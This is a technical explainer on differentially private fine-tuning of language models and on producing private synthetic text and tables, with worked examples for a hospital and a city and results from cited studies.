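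Parts of a model that must be learned from scratch, even small ones, are hard to train privately. To classify reviews, developers usually attach a new output layer with random weights. Li and colleagues instead had the model fill in a missing word after the review, such as "great" or "terrible", which is almost the same task it learned in pretraining. For the smaller RoBERTa model at ε = 3, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 86.1% to 91.9%.

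A short calculation shows how noise in millions of directions can do so little damage. Let $g$ be the average clipped gradient, and let the noise on each weight have standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$, the expected loss after one step of plain gradient descent is approximately

$$L(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \left(\frac{\sigma C}{B}\right)^{2} \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

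Only the last term comes from the noise. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the loss's curvature over all the directions in which the weights can move. If the loss curved equally in every direction, this term would grow in proportion to the number of weights, as the pessimists assumed. But if the loss curves noticeably in only a few thousand directions, noise in the millions of flat directions changes the model's output very little.

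Yu and colleagues cite earlier experiments without privacy that make the second case plausible. In those experiments, training a small number of random combinations of the weights achieved most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, and larger models needed fewer combinations. Yu and colleagues did not test this under differential privacy, though, and they described why the noise appears harmless as an open theoretical question.

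### Fitting a training step into memory

DP-SGD needs the length of each record's gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights, one record's gradient takes 32 GB at four bytes per number, so a few of them would fill a large GPU.

LoRA avoids most of the memory needed for per-record gradients by training far fewer weights. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + LR$, keeps $W$ fixed, and trains only $L$, which has $r$ columns, and $R$, which has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. The product $LR$ starts at zero, so training starts from the pretrained model. With 20 million trained weights in total, one record's gradient takes 80 MB, compared with 32 GB for full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-Large, Yu and colleagues measured 6.1 GB of memory for private LoRA and 27.9 GB for private full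 fine-tuning. Each pass over the data took 271 seconds with LoRA and 715 seconds with full fine-tuning.

The evidence is less clear on whether LoRA also produces a better model than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found it about as good at ε = 8 and somewhat worse at ε = 3. In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) used a model with 8 billion weights, about 65 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. They found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning by up to 11 percentage points in the accuracy of classifiers trained on the model's output. Differences in model size or settings may explain the disagreement.

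Training fewer weights sometimes gives worse results. Kurakin and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which trains only a few tens of thousands of numbers placed before the model's input. It failed until they changed the starting values and the optimiser, and even then it did worse than LoRA. In Li and colleagues' restaurant task, training only the top two layers of GPT-2 scored 26.9 at ε = 8, less than half the score of full fine-tuning.

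Developers who do want to train large matrices can use ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues introduced. It finds the length of a record's gradient without ever building the gradient. Suppose a layer receives the input $a_k$ at token $k$, and $b_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The record's gradient for that layer is the sum of the products $b_k a_k^{\top}$ over its $T$ tokens, and its squared length is

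$$\lVert g_i \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \sum_{l=1}^{T} (a_k \cdot a_l)(b_k \cdot b_l)$$

The right-hand side needs only two tables of $T \times T$ numbers. For a record of 100 tokens, the two tables hold 20,000 numbers in total, while GPT-2's vocabulary layer has about 38 million weights. The program adds up the squared lengths over all layers and takes the square root to get the length of each record's whole gradient. It then multiplies each record's loss by $\min(1, C/\lVert g_i \rVert)$ and runs a second backward pass to compute gradients. This pass produces the exact sum of the clipped gradients.

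In Li and colleagues' tests, ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of the 2021 version of Opacus, a library from Meta. It needed almost no more memory than ordinary training, but it required the second backward pass. Ghost clipping may not help with LoRA. At rank 8, a LoRA matrix with 4,096 columns has 32,768 weights, while the two tables for a note of 512 tokens hold 524,288 numbers, so storing the gradient takes less memory.

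Gradient accumulation allows training with a batch too large to fit in memory, though it doesn't save time. The Google DeepMind tutorial processes 16 dialogues at a time, clips each dialogue's gradient and adds the results to a running total. After 64 such groups, it adds noise once and updates the weights, so the batch size is 1,024.

### Settings that differ from ordinary fine-tuning

Poor settings probably caused some of the early pessimism. Yu and colleagues privately trained all the weights of the smaller RoBERTa on the sentence-pair task and got 53.1% accuracy at ε = 6.7. Li and colleagues got 82.5% with the same model and task, at a stricter ε = 3. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low figure to badly chosen settings and to 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers more coarsely.

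Developers normally fine-tune with small batches and low learning rates. Without privacy, batch size matters little within limits, because many small steps add up to about the same result as a few large ones. Under DP-SGD, small batches leave too much noise in each step. When Li and colleagues held the number of passes over the restaurant data fixed, large batches with high learning rates produced the best models, while small batches with low learning rates did considerably worse. The ratio of signal to noise in the first 30 steps predicted the final score well.

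They also found that a low clipping norm $C$ worked best, and settled on 0.1, which clipped nearly every gradient. Setting $C$ too high does more harm than setting it too low. If most gradients have a length of 0.5 and the developer sets $C = 10$, clipping changes nothing, but the noise is 20 times larger than it would be at $C = 0.5$. If $C$ is too low, a higher learning rate compensates, and Adam largely does this automatically because it divides each update by the typical size of recent ones.

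The right learning rate is hard to guess, so developers try several. For full fine-tuning on the restaurant task, Li and colleagues considered 60 combinations of settings, made up of five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.002, two batch sizes, three training lengths, and a learning rate that either stayed constant or fell during training.

### What the search costs in privacy

Every trial run on the real records reveals something about them, even if the hospital discards the resulting model, because the choice of the best run depends on the records. Suppose the hospital with 50,000 records trains ten times, each time with an approximate ε of 3.5. Adding the ten values gives a total ε of 35. The bell-curve approximation gives about 14, still far above what the hospital meant to promise.

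Releasing only the best model from a hyperparameter search weakens the privacy guarantee less than releasing all of them. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) analyses a search that tries random settings a random number of times and keeps one result. Even then, ε may double or triple. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the true privacy loss almost reaches the general upper bound, so the increase isn't just a result of loose analysis. The same paper criticises the still common practice of searching exhaustively and reporting the ε of a single run. Published results at a given ε may therefore be somewhat better than a hospital could achieve if it included the search in its ε.

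The simplest remedy is to search for settings on other data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends using a public dataset that resembles the private one and saving the private records for the final run. If a developer searches on private records, the paper recommends reporting a second, weaker guarantee that includes the search. Li and colleagues searched only on the restaurant task and reused almost the same settings elsewhere. For datasets of other sizes, they kept the sampling probability $q$ fixed rather than the batch size, because drawing the same size batch from more records can leave more noise than necessary.

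### Dividing compute between model, batch and steps

With a fixed amount of computing, a larger model leaves less for large batches and for more steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this trade-off for pretraining from scratch. They trained BERT models of 4.5 to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, recorded the loss throughout, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and noise. The amount of computing is approximately

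$$6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{batch size} \times \text{tokens per record} \times \text{steps}$$

For any such budget, they could list every way of dividing it, calculate the noise each one requires, and pick the lowest predicted loss.

The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With $10^{22}$ operations, the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens per weight, while the best ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Well-balanced runs needed 5 to 100 times less computing than plausible but badly balanced ones.

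More computing also stops helping at some point. With 100 million people in the data and ε = 1, the loss barely improved beyond about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Further gains would require data from more people or a higher ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10. VaultGemma, which Google later trained privately from scratch, has about a billion weights.

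This does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger models suit private fine-tuning better, because the two experiments compare different things. Li and colleagues trained large and small models on the same number of records, so the large ones used more compute. The large models had also learned more in pretraining, whereas a private model trained from scratch has to learn everything within its own budget. McKenna and colleagues leave scaling laws for fine-tuning to future work, so a hospital should not take 100 million weights as a target.

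### Choosing which layers receive noise

LoRA limits the form of an update. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, also choose which layers to update, reasoning that noise damages some layers more than others. Choosing with the real records would use up privacy budget, so they first make a stand-in dataset. A commercial model writes generic texts from a prompt such as "write a movie review". For each private record, the program gives a vote to the most similar generic text. It then adds noise to the votes, keeps the most popular texts and labels them by a second noisy vote. This process uses ε = 0.3 of the privacy budget, and anything done with the stand-in data afterwards uses no more.

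The program next trains different sets of layers on part of the stand-in data and tests them on the rest. During this trial, it replaces random noise with a disturbance of the same size, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. It then selects the layers that still do well and trains only those on the real records with the remaining privacy budget.

At ε = 5, this raised the average accuracy of Meta's OPT-350M across four classification tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%, and that of RoBERTa-Large from 74.9% to 76.1%. The worst-case disturbance was essential. On the sentence-pair task, RoBERTa-Large reached 79.7% with it, but only 74.5% when the trial used random noise and 73.7% when it used no disturbance, both lower than the 77.7% from training every layer.

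Sha and colleagues measured these gains with only 1,024 training records and batches of 64, so each weight received roughly 30 times as much noise as in the 50,000-record example at the same clipping norm. With more records, the noise does less damage, which leaves less room for improvement. The gain also may not carry over to models with billions of weights.

### Software

The two main libraries for private training are Opacus, for PyTorch, and JAX-Privacy, for Google's JAX. Both can compute and clip the separate gradients, add the noise and track ε. Writing this code from scratch is risky because privacy bugs are hard to notice. As McKenna and colleagues warn in their JAX-Privacy paper, a model learns unusually well if the code skips clipping or adds too little noise, whereas a normal bug makes training fail.

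Using a privacy library doesn't prevent every mistake. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines Opacus with rank-8 LoRA but calculates ε with a Gaussian differential privacy accountant. If that accountant relies on the bell-curve approximation, the reported ε can be too low. Google DeepMind's tutorial shuffles its dialogues and takes them in order, so anyone who copies it needs an accountant that covers this method or has to switch to random sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that packing several short notes into one training sequence to save time can also change what the guarantee covers.

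### A recipe for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 discharge notes, each from a different patient, and one server with eight 40 GB GPUs. The example settings below follow those that worked in the studies above, but no one has tested this exact combination.

| Setting | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Model | 4 billion weights, openly available, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Trained weights | LoRA of rank 16 in the attention and feed-forward layers |
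| Privacy unit | one patient, with one note of up to 512 tokens |
| Target | ε = 4, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch | 2,000 notes on average, drawn at random, with gradient accumulation |
| Length of training | 250 steps, about ten passes over the notes |
| Clipping norm | 0.001 |
| Noise multiplier | about 1.1, set by the accountant |
| Learning rate | the best of five values from 0.0001 to 0.005 |

A model of this size takes 16 GB, which leaves room on each GPU for the separate gradients. The δ is just below $1/n^{1.1}$, which is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ for 50,000 patients. The clipping norm comes from the tutorial, which also trained LoRA matrices in a 4-billion-weight model. The hospital should confirm on other data that this norm clips nearly every gradient.

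The hospital could use MIMIC notes for the search, if its agreement permits, and keep $q$ at 0.04. Trying five learning rates with two training lengths each takes ten runs. The hospital then removes names and numbers from its own notes as well as it can and trains on them once.

By the compute formula, the final run needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about three and a half hours on a server that performs 5 × 10¹⁴ per second. A second backward pass for ghost clipping would add up to two thirds to that time, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one. Ten trial runs of the same size would then take about two and a half days, so the search takes far more time than the privacy steps. Private training only slightly reduced the quality of the tutorial's model at the same ε, but the gap for a hospital's model will probably differ.

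If the 50,000 notes came from only 10,000 patients, the hospital would instead combine each patient's notes into one gradient and sample patients. To keep $q$ at 0.04, it could use only 400 patients per batch, which would make the noise in each averaged update five times as large.

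## How does a privately fine-tuned model produce synthetic records?

Once the model is trained, it generates synthetic records one token at a time, like any other text. Someone has to decide which kinds of record to ask for, and how many of each. Suppose a city has 50,000 written service requests, each from a different account, and wants to give a university a synthetic version. One of the requests is the tenant's complaint about her heating.

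### One request from start to finish

The city first removes names and numbers as well as it can. It then puts the coded fields of each request in front of the text:

> Category: heating | District: 4 | Urgency: high
>
> No heat since Thursday. My son is on a ventilator at home and the space heater keeps tripping the breaker. […]

This first line is the prefix. During private fine-tuning, the model learns to continue each prefix with a matching request, so the city can later ask for urgent heating complaints from district 4 without putting a real one in the prompt. The prefixes must come from a fixed public list. If the city built the list from the requests, a category that only one tenant had used would reveal her complaint.

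The city trains with DP-SGD, clipping each request's gradient separately. With the same settings as the 50,000-record example, μ is 0.83 and ε is about 3.5.

It also needs to know how often to use each prefix, and those proportions come from private records too. The city therefore counts the requests under each prefix and adds Gaussian noise to every count. The tenant's request changes one count by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives μ = 0.1. The squares of μ add up, and the total is

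$$\mu = \sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.836$$

which raises ε by only about 0.03.

The counts use little of the privacy budget, but the noise makes small ones unreliable. With 20 categories, 10 districts and 3 levels of urgency, there are 600 prefixes, with an average of 83 requests each. Suppose 200 of them never occur. If the city turns negative counts into zeros, noise leaves each empty prefix with an average of about four requests, or 800 false requests across all 200. Dropping every prefix with a noisy count below 30 removes nearly all of these false requests, but it also removes most of the real prefixes that have only 20 requests.

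To generate a record, the program draws a prefix $c$ with probability $\hat p(c)$, its share of the noisy counts, and the model writes the text $x$:

$$Q(c, x) = \hat p(c)\; p_\theta(x \mid c)$$

The city can then discard bad samples, as long as the filter doesn't use the real requests. The city gives the university the remaining records, along with ε, δ and the privacy unit (one account).

### Tests on reviews and customer feedback

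In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) tested this recipe on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, with the type of business and the star rating as the prefix. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 4 per review and sampled 100,000 reviews from each. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic reviews to predict the rating and the type of business, and measured the classifiers' accuracy on real reviews.

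| Training data for the classifier | Star rating (%) | Type of business (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, no privacy | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Synthetic, smallest GPT-2, no privacy | 68.9 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic, smallest GPT-2, ε = 4 | 66.6 | 74.8 |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 Large, no privacy | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 Large, ε = 4 | 69.4 | 75.7 |
| Real reviews, classifier trained privately at ε = 4 | 70.1 | 76.4 |

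When a classifier was trained on synthetic reviews from GPT-2 Large instead of real ones, its accuracy on star ratings fell by 4.0 points. Privacy accounts for only 1.5 of those points, and the rest comes from replacing 1.9 million real reviews with 100,000 synthetic ones. Training the classifier privately on the real reviews worked slightly better, but that uses the whole privacy budget on one classifier.

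Other comparisons were less favourable. Private fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 Large's MAUVE score from 0.72 to 0.61. MAUVE groups texts by meaning and compares how often each group occurs in the two collections, with 1 being a perfect match. The private model's reviews were also shorter, averaging 84.5 tokens compared with 89.4 without privacy.

The privacy guarantee in this experiment has two gaps. Yue and colleagues sampled prefixes in the exact proportions found in the real data, without adding noise, because they considered the privacy loss from this step small. Kurakin and colleagues found that GPT-2's pretraining data included 36,188 pages from Yelp's website, so the model may have learned some of the reviews treated as private before private training began. This could also have made its output look better.

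The second experiment used a million confidential pieces of customer feedback on Microsoft products, so public pages are less of a concern. It is the closest published test to a collection of service requests. Yue and colleagues used three undisclosed attributes of the feedback as the prefix and trained a classifier to predict each.

| Training data for the classifier | Attribute 1, 5 classes (%) | Attribute 2, 45 classes (%) | Attribute 3, 5 classes (%) |
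|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 69.0 | 71.6 | 56.3 |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 66.4 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 64.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

The attribute with 45 classes lost 18 points, nearly 16 of them before any privacy was added. Yue and colleagues blame the smaller dataset and the number of classes. A city with dozens of complaint types should expect similar trouble. Lowering the noise wouldn't fix it, but a better generator might, since GPT-2 was already an old model in 2022.

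Little later work uses text that more closely resembles support tickets or municipal requests. Most researchers have used public text, such as reviews, news and medical abstracts. *DP-RFT* (2026), which trains a generator on noisy votes from private records, includes meeting transcripts, but people in a meeting talk to one another rather than ask an office for help.

### What leaks and what disappears

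To test for leakage, Yue and colleagues planted five invented reviews in the Yelp data, each with a private detail: a name, a street address, a phone number, an email address or a licence plate. They inserted each review 1, 10 or 100 times. They then searched the synthetic reviews for the details, and ranked each detail among 10,000 similar ones by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model had learned nothing about the planted details, their average rank would be about 5,000.

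| Copies of each planted review | Average rank, no privacy | Average rank, ε = 4 | Details in the synthetic text, no privacy | Details in the synthetic text, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,017 | 3,926 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,320 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 969 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that private training effectively eliminates the risk at every level of repetition, but that is too strong for 100 copies. Five random ranks would average 969 or less only about once in 4,500 tries, so the private model had very probably learned something about the planted details. This doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee, which covers one review. For 100 copies the bound is ε = 400, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

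Yue and colleagues also tested whether a theme that many people mention still appears in the synthetic records. They had a version of GPT-3 write reviews praising Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, and added different numbers of these reviews to the training data.

| Van Gogh reviews in the training data | In the synthetic data, no privacy | In the synthetic data, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
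| 1,000 | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57,040 | 32,271 |

When 1,000 reviews contained the theme, about one in 1,900, the private model produced it a hundred times too rarely. With 10,000 such reviews, the theme appeared three times too often in the model's output. A researcher who counted ventilators in the city's synthetic requests could therefore get a number that is far too low or far too high. Reviews written by GPT-3 are probably more alike than reviews by different people, which may explain some of the excess. The sampling method may also have contributed, because Yue and colleagues drew each token only from the 50 most likely ones and excluded the least likely tokens that together made up a tenth of the probability.

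### Changing the loss, the trained weights and the sampling

Kurakin and colleagues used the same method with an 8-billion-weight model. To fix the problem they had found in earlier work, they removed from the model's pretraining data every passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the test datasets.

They also changed the loss. Standard fine-tuning teaches the model to predict every token, including those of the prefix. The city never needs the model to predict a prefix, because the program always supplies one. If the prefix takes up the first $k$ of $n$ tokens, Kurakin and colleagues compute the loss only on the rest:

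$$L = -\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Clipping limits the length of each record's gradient, so training the model to write the prefix "Category: heating" can reduce how much it learns from the complaint itself. Kurakin and colleagues also suspect that noise in the prefix's part of the gradient makes the model follow prefixes less reliably. Under differential privacy, they usually got better results when they left the prefix out of the loss.

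They also recommend dividing the loss by the number of tokens. Without this step, the best clipping norm for Yelp was about 2,000, a value few developers would think to try. With it, a norm of 1 worked, and the model predicted 43% of tokens correctly instead of 29%.

The choice of trained weights made a large difference. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-based classifiers, with ε = 1 in every column except the first.

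| Dataset | Real text, no privacy | Real text, private classifier | Synthetic, full fine-tuning | Synthetic, prompt tuning | Synthetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 93.7 | 88.6 | 79.1 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 97.6 | 94.3 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| News, 4 classes | 93.7 | 89.8 | 65.7 | 83.9 | 89.4 |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning by about 11 points on the reviews and 24 on the news. On both sets of reviews, classifiers trained on LoRA's synthetic text also beat those trained privately on the real text. This is possible because the generator brings in knowledge from its pretraining. The benefit was far larger for a small classifier with no pretraining, which scored 69.3% on film reviews when trained privately on real text and 87.6% when trained on LoRA's synthetic text.

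All three tasks are easy, though, because they have only a handful of classes and a few words are often enough to identify the right one. The stated privacy guarantees are also a little loose because Kurakin and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records, did not count their hyperparameter search in ε, and calculated ε as if they had sampled the data randomly when they had shuffled it.

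They recommend generating text at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In a test on film reviews, the small classifier's accuracy was 78.4% with text sampled at a temperature of 0.6, 84.2% at 1 and 60.0% at 1.4. BERT's accuracy varied less, at 80.7%, 85.3% and 84.1%. Restricting sampling to the 100 most likely tokens recovered most of the accuracy lost at 1.4. None of these adjustments did much better than a temperature of 1 with no restriction on tokens.

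Generating six times as many film reviews as the original dataset contained also helped slightly, raising BERT's accuracy from 87.2% to 88.7%. The university could also use part of the synthetic data to choose a classifier's settings, because Kurakin and colleagues found that rankings of settings on synthetic reviews largely agreed with rankings on real ones.

### A small generator guided by topics

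Some organisations cannot privately train a model with 8 billion weights, and some collections of records lack useful coded fields. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) address both problems using a generator with 140 million weights.

The researchers first trained the small generator on public text. A 2-billion-parameter model described 430 million web documents by attributes such as type, keywords and tone, and the generator learned to write each document from its description. Separately, the researchers grouped more than six million Wikipedia pages into 1,300 topics and gave each topic ten keywords.

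A program then uses the private records for the first time. It assigns each record to the nearest topic, counts the records per topic and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the counts. The generator trains privately on pairs of keywords and records. To produce synthetic data, the program draws topics according to the noisy counts and gives their keywords to the generator. The keywords serve the same purpose as the city's prefixes, and they reveal nothing about the records because they come from Wikipedia.

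Tan and colleagues trained other models on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. For medical abstracts, they measured how often a small model predicted the next word correctly. In the other two tasks, models sorted reviews into five classes. All figures are for ε = 1.

| Generator | Weights | Medical abstracts (%) | Peer reviews (%) | Yelp reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-guided model | 140 million | 34.5 | 46.2 | 67.7 |
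| BART, the same model without topics or extra preparation | 140 million | 26.7 | 25.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | about 120 million | 26.8 | 35.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, all weights | 1.5 billion | 36.8 | 45.4 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, LoRA | 1.5 billion | 34.9 | 46.0 | 67.7 |

The small model nearly matches one eleven times its size on two of these tasks. On Yelp, all the generators do about equally well, so that task does little to distinguish them. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which they label an upper bound, with batches of 256 instead of 4,096 to save compute. Small batches seriously hurt training under DP-SGD, so the large model would probably have done better with larger ones.

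A further experiment measured the perplexity of a model trained on the synthetic text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. At ε = 1, training the generator on topic keywords cut perplexity from 573 to 292, and preparing it on public documents cut it further to 126. Without privacy, the same two steps only cut it from 63 to 49 and then to 48. The preparation helps much more under privacy because it teaches the generator to follow keywords before private training adds noise.

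### Filtering the samples

Privately fine-tuned models write some bad records. One synthetic restaurant review from Yue and colleagues' GPT-2 Large contains the lines "Food and service was great. Food was just average and very mediocre." A city could remove duplicates, fragments and requests that a general model flags as contradicting themselves or their prefix. This filtering is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

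Such filters can easily remove the wrong records. At ε = 4, the plain BART generator in Tan and colleagues' experiments wrote a medical abstract that was mostly a string of near-identical compound names, while another method, which prompted GPT-3.5, produced fluent abstracts. A fluency filter would have discarded BART's text and kept GPT-3.5's, yet models trained on the two collections predicted real abstracts about equally well, at 30.5% and 30.3%. Filters that favour typical records also bring back the sameness of prompted data.

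Comparing samples with the real records uses some of the privacy budget. Tan and colleagues tested a method that generates more records than needed and keeps a subset that better matches noisy statistics of the real ones. For medical abstracts generated by the smallest GPT-2, this raised next-word accuracy by 0.3 points at ε = 4 and 0.8 at ε = 1. RewardDS (2025) instead trains a scoring model privately on the real records, then uses its scores to discard weak samples and improve others. A scoring model can detect poor answers that simple similarity measures would miss, but it learns from noisy gradients, as the generator does, and its training counts towards ε.

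### Rows of a table

Many records are rows of a table, which a program can turn into text for a language model:

> age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k,

If each word and comma counts as a token, only three of these twelve tokens are data. The other nine are the same in every row, so they reveal nothing about anyone. DP-SGD treats all twelve alike, so part of the privacy budget is used to learn fixed tokens such as the commas. *DP-2Stage* (Afonja, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a privately trained GPT-2 struggled to learn even the column names.

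Their remedy is to teach the model the format first, by training it without privacy on a table that contains no private data. For this table, they tried random values that fit the real columns, and also an unrelated public table. The model then trains privately on the real rows, with the loss from data weighted at 0.65 and the loss from everything else at 0.35. They also kept the columns in a fixed order, because shuffling them for every batch, which is common in non-private training, gives the model more to learn from noisy updates.

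The next table shows how well classifiers trained on the synthetic rows predicted a column in the real data. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Training data for the classifier | Census: high income | Airline: satisfied passenger | Texas hospitals: high risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rows | 69.9 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-2, no privacy | 68.9 | 89.6 | 83.9 |
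| GPT-2, ε = 1, no format stage | 27.8 | 60.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-2, ε = 1, random values first | 21.2 | 68.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-2, ε = 1, unrelated table first | 30.4–31.6 | 52.5–55.2 | 74.3–74.8 |

Without privacy, GPT-2 imitates all three tables well. At ε = 1, the format stage fixes the poor hospital results, but only when it uses an unrelated real table. A table of random values makes the hospital results much worse and the airline results better. In a random table no column predicts any other, so the model may learn that columns are unrelated and then have to unlearn this during private training. That doesn't explain the airline results, and Afonja and colleagues leave open what makes a good practice table.

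Tran and Xiong (2024), in *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models*, built a similar two-stage method called DP-LLMTGen, with random tables, LoRA and the larger Llama 2. For numbers, they add the squared difference between the predicted and true values to the loss. The usual loss penalises 19.0 and 10.1 about equally when the true value is 10.0, since each gets one digit wrong. The published formula takes the prediction from the single most likely token at each position, which a small change in the weights rarely alters, so it is hard to see how gradient descent uses the added term. Tran and Xiong nevertheless report that the combined loss improved their results.

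Both versions with random values assume that column names, categories and numerical ranges are public. Column names and categories often are. For ranges, the owner should use limits known in advance, such as 0 to 100 for the Barthel Index, instead of the minimum and maximum in the records.

When only this schema is public, a language model can write a more realistic practice table than one filled with random numbers. Shlomi Hod, Lucas Rosenblatt and Julia Stoyanovich proposed this in 2025 and called the result surrogate public data. The model receives the column names, types and permitted ranges, then writes either the rows or a program that generates them. The table uses no privacy budget. It has the faults of any table made by zero-shot prompting, but private training can correct some of them later. Hod and colleagues found that surrogate data was a good substitute for real public data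 in preparing private classifiers, but was less useful for choosing the settings of private generators.

### When noisy counts beat a language model

For an ordinary table, an older family of methods usually works better than any of these. These older methods select small groups of columns, count every combination of values in each group, and add noise to the counts. They then fit a joint distribution to the noisy counts and draw rows from it. AIM, a leading example from 2022, works in rounds, each time measuring a group of columns that its current estimate fits poorly.

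For the 1,000 patients who lived alone or with others, noisy counts can recover the difference in readmission rates that the marginals hide, with little loss of privacy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of the four counts gives μ = 0.1, or ε ≈ 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The estimated readmission rate would still be about 50% (± 2 points) for patients living alone and 7% (± 1 point) for the others.

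Ponomareva and colleagues conclude in their survey that count-based methods currently outperform generative models on simpler and more realistic tables. They report that AIM, one such method, beat the two-stage GPT-2 by a significant margin. DP-LLMTGen matched the statistics of real tables better than several older methods did, but it produced better training data than the count-based ones in only 3 of 10 comparisons, which did not include AIM. AIM's lead author, Ryan McKenna, co-wrote the survey, which also notes that a recent benchmark favouring AIM left out language models. Still, direct comparisons on ordinary tables favour count-based methods.

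Counting fails when a pattern depends on many columns at once. If each column has ten possible values, two columns have 100 combinations and five have 100,000. With 50,000 records, each five-column combination appears 0.5 times on average, far below noise of 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe two datasets where a language model trained privately from scratch clearly beat AIM for this reason. One was artificial, designed so that counts over a few columns would miss its patterns, and the other was Wikipedia text treated as a table. Pretrained models can also use the meaning of column names, for instance to predict that few teenagers have a doctorate. When researchers replaced the names with random ones, the synthetic data got worse.

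Counting methods can't handle free text, because almost every entry is unique. Service requests combine free text with coded fields. With three coded fields the city could count every prefix, but ten fields with ten values each would give ten billion prefixes. The city could instead generate the coded fields with a method like AIM and give each synthetic row to the language model as a prefix, so that the model's share of the privacy budget goes toward learning what tenants write.

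## Can prompting with real records be made private, and does it do as well?

To fine-tune a model privately, a city needs the model's weights, a lot of computing power and tens of thousands of requests. Few-shot prompting requires none of these. The city could show a model three real heating complaints and ask for more like them, but this would expose the tenants in two ways.

One risk is that the company running the model receives the complaints. Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, point out that an untrustworthy operator could read them, as could an intruder who gets past the operator's interface. They also cite a flaw in an open-source library that caused ChatGPT to leak users' chat histories. The city can avoid this risk by running an open model on its own machines.

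The output can also repeat the complaints, wherever the model runs. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) print a Reddit post by a 25-year-old who is homeless with a twin sister and the sister's autistic daughter. They had fallen a month behind on their $2,200 rent in Los Angeles County. A language model asked to anonymise the post changed these details to siblings in their mid-20s, a niece with special needs, a rent of around $2,000 and a major city in California, but anyone who knows the family would still recognise them.

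The randomness in how models choose tokens gives little protection on its own. Suppose a model mentions a ventilator in half of its texts when the tenant's complaint is in the prompt, and in one text in a million when it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 500,000, so ε would be at least 13 for a single synthetic request, and a rarer detail would raise it.

### Averaging over many prompts

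Private inference limits how much each record can affect the choice of each token. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, do this as follows:

1. Divide the records into separate batches of, say, 250. A fixed formula assigns each record to a batch from its own text, so adding or removing one record never moves another.
2. Put each record in its own prompt, with a request for similar text.
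3. Have the model compute a score for every possible next token in each of the 250 prompts.
4. Clip the scores so that they lie between $-c$ and $c$, and average them over the batch.
5. Draw one token at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\bar z/\tau}$, where $\bar z$ is its average score and τ is the temperature.
6. Add this token to the end of all 250 prompts and return to step 3.

The noise comes from step 5, which is how language models ordinarily choose a token. If a batch has $s$ records, removing one changes each average score by at most $c/s$, and so changes the probability of any token by a factor of at most $e^{2c/(s\tau)}$. Amin and colleagues generated good text with $c = 10$, $s = 250$ and $\tau = 2$, which makes the factor about 1.04. If the synthetic request so far reads "my son is on a", the tenant's prompt will strongly favour "ventilator", but it can raise that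 word's probability only from, for example, 1% to 1.04%.

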